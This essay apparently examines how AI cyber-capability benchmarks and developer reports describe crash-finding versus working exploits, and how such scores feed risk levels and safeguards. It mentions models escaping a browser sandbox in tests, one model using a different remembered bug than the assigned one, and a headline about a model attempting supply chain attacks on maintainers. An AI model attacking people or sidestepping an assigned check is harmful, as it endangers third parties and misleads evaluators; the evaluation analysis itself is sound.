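A report can use the term "proof-of-concept exploit" without stating what the checker required. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two internal tests of GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised for security work. In one, the model gets the current release of an open-source project and has to write "proof-of-concept exploits with the maximum possible impact". In the other, it searches a project with a known bug and earns points for severe findings, a working proof of concept and a good written report. OpenAI does not say whether a crash counts as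 a working proof of concept.

Both tests also grade the write-up. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on the second test, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. A model's score on that test could therefore fall even if its exploits improved.

In the same announcement, OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 vulnerabilities in an operating-system kernel that "can lead to privilege escalation", meaning that an attacker could gain higher permissions. This describes what the bugs might allow, but OpenAI does not say how many of them the model turned into working exploits.

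### Reproduction described as discovery

Lushbinary's *GPT-5.5-Cyber vs Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor's blog post, compares the two models' CyberGym scores, 85.6% and 83.8%, and presents the models as rivals in "AI-driven vulnerability discovery". But CyberGym's standard task gives the agent a description of a bug that someone else has already discovered. The 1.8-point lead is also only about 27 tasks, fewer than the roughly 60 that may have inadequate descriptions. Lushbinary does warn readers not to choose a product based on such a small gap.

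Other coverage describes the tests correctly. In its report on GPT-5.5-Cyber, the newsletter CyberMaterial explains that CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities and that ExploitGym tests whether it can turn vulnerabilities into working exploits. It also gives both scores. The new version gained 3.8 percentage points on CyberGym (from 81.8% to 85.6%) and 13.55 on ExploitGym (from 25.95% to 39.5%), so a report with only the CyberGym score would have missed most of the improvement.

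The sources disagree about which model had the lower scores. CyberMaterial attributes them to an earlier preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Lushbinary attributes the 81.8% to the ordinary GPT-5.5, and Neowin attributes the 25.95% to that same model. The increase could therefore reflect either progress between two versions of the specialised model or the difference between a general model and a specialised one.

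The headline of SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* continues "but Falls Short on Exploits", which separates finding bugs from exploiting them. The article takes this distinction from Anthropic's own test. Journalists can easily make the distinction when a developer reports the two abilities separately.

### Crash tests and exploit tests in model reports

Anthropic described CyberGym accurately when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, CyberGym tests "targeted vulnerability reproduction". Mythos Preview scored 83% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Both models also solved every task Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. No one could have predicted from either result that Mythos Preview would have ten times as many successes as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym.

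One of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access to Mythos Preview was the model's ability to find unknown bugs and build exploits for them. The decision did not depend on the model's CyberGym score. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic tested the model on finding and exploiting unknown bugs because no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough at the time. They also write that a proof of concept, which the older benchmarks measured, "only indicates that a bug is reproducible or reachable" and does not show that an attacker could use the bug to cause harm.

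Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, writes that its index of cyber capabilities now shows large differences between models because models can still improve their scores on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch is less certain how much better Mythos Preview is at finding vulnerabilities.

Later model reports rely more on exploit tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports five capability tests, not including CyberGym. The tests show the gap between finding and exploiting bugs that SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for bugs at every access level but blocks searches of compiled programs, which it considers more likely to serve attackers. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic also blocks exploit generation.

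Anthropic also uses comparisons between models to choose safeguards. It judged Claude Sonnet 5 much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so it gave Sonnet 5 protections similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card, and named ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym as examples.

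OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also leaves out CyberGym. Its closest equivalent is SEC-bench Pro, which counts a crash as success. OpenAI describes it as a measure of vulnerability discovery, although the benchmark tells the agent which source files to examine. Most of the other cyber tests require exploits. OpenAI previously used its own capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench to judge whether models reached its High level of cyber capability, but retired both because the scores had become too high to be informative.

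| Model | Crash or bug-finding tests | Exploit tests | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | CyberGym | Exploits for newly found bugs; Firefox 147 | Limited release |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSS-Fuzz, which also covers exploitation | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 | Source-code bug searches allowed, exploit generation blocked |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Two internal tests of bug finding | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | High level, below Critical |
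| GPT-6 Astra | SEC-bench Pro | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Sandbox Bench, tests led by experts | Critical level |

### One benchmark name, different tests

Results can be labelled accurately even when the test behind them has changed. OpenAI ran an earlier version of SEC-bench Pro with 183 browser-engine bugs. The later version has 344 bugs and includes the Linux kernel. OpenAI also changed the checker because it found that the public one could not reliably trace a crash to the intended source files. In OpenAI's version, an additional AI agent reads the record of each run and tests whether repairing those files stops the PoV from working. OpenAI's results are therefore not directly comparable with those in the SEC-bench Pro paper.

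OpenAI also used a revised version of ExploitGym, with 869 tasks instead of 898 and no internet access during runs. As in the original, a flag counts only if a judge confirms that the agent exploited the intended bug. OpenAI announced a 42.4% success rate for Astra, which would be about 368 tasks if it comes from the revised version, or 381 if it comes from the original.

In August, OpenAI described ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym, partly because more defences, such as V8's sandbox, "remain enabled". This implies that OpenAI ran ExploitGym with at least the V8 sandbox off. OpenAI's other reason was that ExploitBench gives the agent less information about the bug. This is debatable, because ExploitBench provides the patch, while ExploitGym provides a PoV. Astra scored higher on ExploitBench, but the two benchmarks use different bugs and scoring rules, so its scores don't show which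 is harder.

### What a crash score can add to a risk judgement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company judges dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they require. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first as the ability to produce "functional zero-day exploits" of every severity, with no human involved, for "many hardened real-world critical systems", meaning systems with strong defences. The second is the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

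A success on CyberGym's standard task meets very little of the first condition.

| The Critical condition | A CyberGym success |
|---|---|
| The bug is unknown | The agent gets a description of a known bug |
| The model builds a working exploit | The model causes a sanitizer crash |
| The target is a hardened, critical system | The target is a test build, usually entered through a fuzz harness |
| The model works without human help | The agent works without human help |

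A low crash score could still help rule out the Critical level. A model that rarely triggers memory bugs, even when given a description of them, is unlikely to find and exploit unknown ones in many well-defended systems. This reasoning doesn't cover logic flaws or the compiler bugs that rarely cause crashes. It also no longer applies to models that score above 80%, because a model with a high score may be either strong or weak at exploiting bugs.

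A crash test on current software, with no bug description, would be more relevant to the part of the condition about finding unknown flaws. The evaluators would still need a separate exploit test on a build with its defences enabled.

OpenAI classed GPT-5.6-Cyber below Critical, although the model had helped OpenAI's researchers find two previously unknown V8 bugs that together allowed an escape from V8's heap sandbox. The only reason OpenAI gives is that the model's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was not large enough. The decision is consistent with the first condition for Critical, which requires a model to develop exploits for many systems without human help.

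OpenAI's strongest evidence for Astra came from two experiments in which its security experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas or direction. Astra had web access and could use up to 64 helper agents. According to OpenAI, it first broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours, using bugs it had found itself. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the released version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the released version. In the other experiment, it found unknown bugs in a hardened operating system and gained higher permissions within 12 hours.

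These experiments meet nearly all of the first condition, but they covered only two targets, and the condition requires "many" systems. The results of an outside evaluation are less clear on this point. Irregular, a security testing company, had Astra attempt 226 challenges on real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

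The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular gave the model no access to the public internet and may have used different time limits and targets. Together, they show that Astra can exploit at least two hardened systems and many less protected ones. OpenAI had to judge whether this amounts to "many hardened" systems, and it cautiously chose the level that requires stronger safeguards. A crash score would not have helped OpenAI decide, because the uncertainty is about which defences Astra can defeat.

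### Mistakes by critics of crash benchmarks

Lee and Brumley overstate their criticism when they write that existing benchmarks "treat a crash as exploitation success". Wang and colleagues compare ExploitGym with 11 earlier benchmarks and list four that include exploit tasks: NYU CTF, Cybench, CVE-Bench and BountyBench. Lee and Brumley describe BountyBench's separate exploit task in their own introduction. Several of the other seven benchmarks test patching or secure programming, so they don't treat a crash as an exploit either.

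The claim seems plausible, perhaps because the four exploit benchmarks were small. They contain 320 tasks in total, while CyberGym alone has 1,507. Cheng and colleagues make the point more carefully, writing that earlier benchmarks "typically" measured whether a model could show that a vulnerability exists.

An ExploitGym run counts only if the agent has captured the flag, so the language model that judges runs can reject a completed attack but can't turn a failed one into a success. Lee and Brumley also wrongly describe the result as a pass or fail decided by a language model, though they describe the flag and the helper program correctly later in the same paper.

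They make a similar mistake when they write that a language model judged the results of *Patch-to-PoC*, the study of 100 Linux kernel bugs. That study used a script and a manual check.

CVE-Bench tests attacks on web applications. It counts outcomes such as an altered database, which a memory sanitizer would not detect. Lee and Brumley incorrectly write that CVE-Bench uses fuzz harnesses as entry points and sanitizers to detect success. That description fits CyberGym, which they discuss in the next sentence, so they may have attached it to the wrong benchmark.

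None of these errors affects ExploitBench's own measurements. Lee and Brumley's broader objection still applies to ExploitGym, whose pass-or-fail score does not show how far a failed attempt got.

### What to report beside a score

A reader can interpret a score much more easily with five further facts:

- what the agent had at the start, such as a description, patch or PoV
- which build it attacked and which mitigations were on
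- what the checker required
- how many attempts it had, and its limit on time, turns or tokens
- the highest level of control it reached

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. It published more details in the system card two days later.

| Fact | First announcement | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Known vulnerabilities | Source code, description, patch, vulnerable and fixed builds, and debugging tools, but no PoV |
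| Build and mitigations | No details | V8 with its usual defences where that version supports them, outside a full browser |
| Checker | No details | 16 capability checks, with full credit for code execution |
| Attempts and limits | No details | Five attempts per bug, with no turn limit given in the test description |
| Highest level of control | "Exploits" | Code execution on every task |

OpenAI added two useful qualifications in the first announcement. It was concerned that Astra might have seen the bugs during training, and it had run the model with the access it gives approved defenders, not the default public settings.

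OpenAI combined the results of all five attempts, so the score depends on the number of attempts and doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds. Suppose a model runs its own code in half of its attempts on every bug, and each attempt is independent. With five attempts, it would succeed at least once on about 97% of the bugs (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97), and its chance of a perfect score on all 41 would be about 27% (0.96875⁴¹). With the three attempts that Lee and Brumley used, that chance would be less than half a percent. Astra is probably more reliable than this hypothetical model, because OpenAI reports that it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tested.

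The checker also doesn't identify which bug the model used. On one task, OpenAI found that Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, recalled another V8 bug from its training and used that to run code. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had built an unusually reliable exploit for the assigned bug, so that bug was exploitable. But Astra's 100% score doesn't prove that all 41 bugs are, because the model may have used a different bug on other tasks too.

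Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* is short but includes most of these details. Socket, a security company, lists what the agent received, explains that the score combines five attempts, and notes that the score does not measure whether Astra could find and exploit bugs in any browser it encountered.

OpenAI's claim would be more informative if it said that GPT-6 Astra was given descriptions and patches for 41 known V8 bugs and, on every task, ran its own code in at least one of five attempts. It would also say that the code ran in a version of V8 outside the full browser, and that in at least one attempt the model used a different bug from the one assigned.
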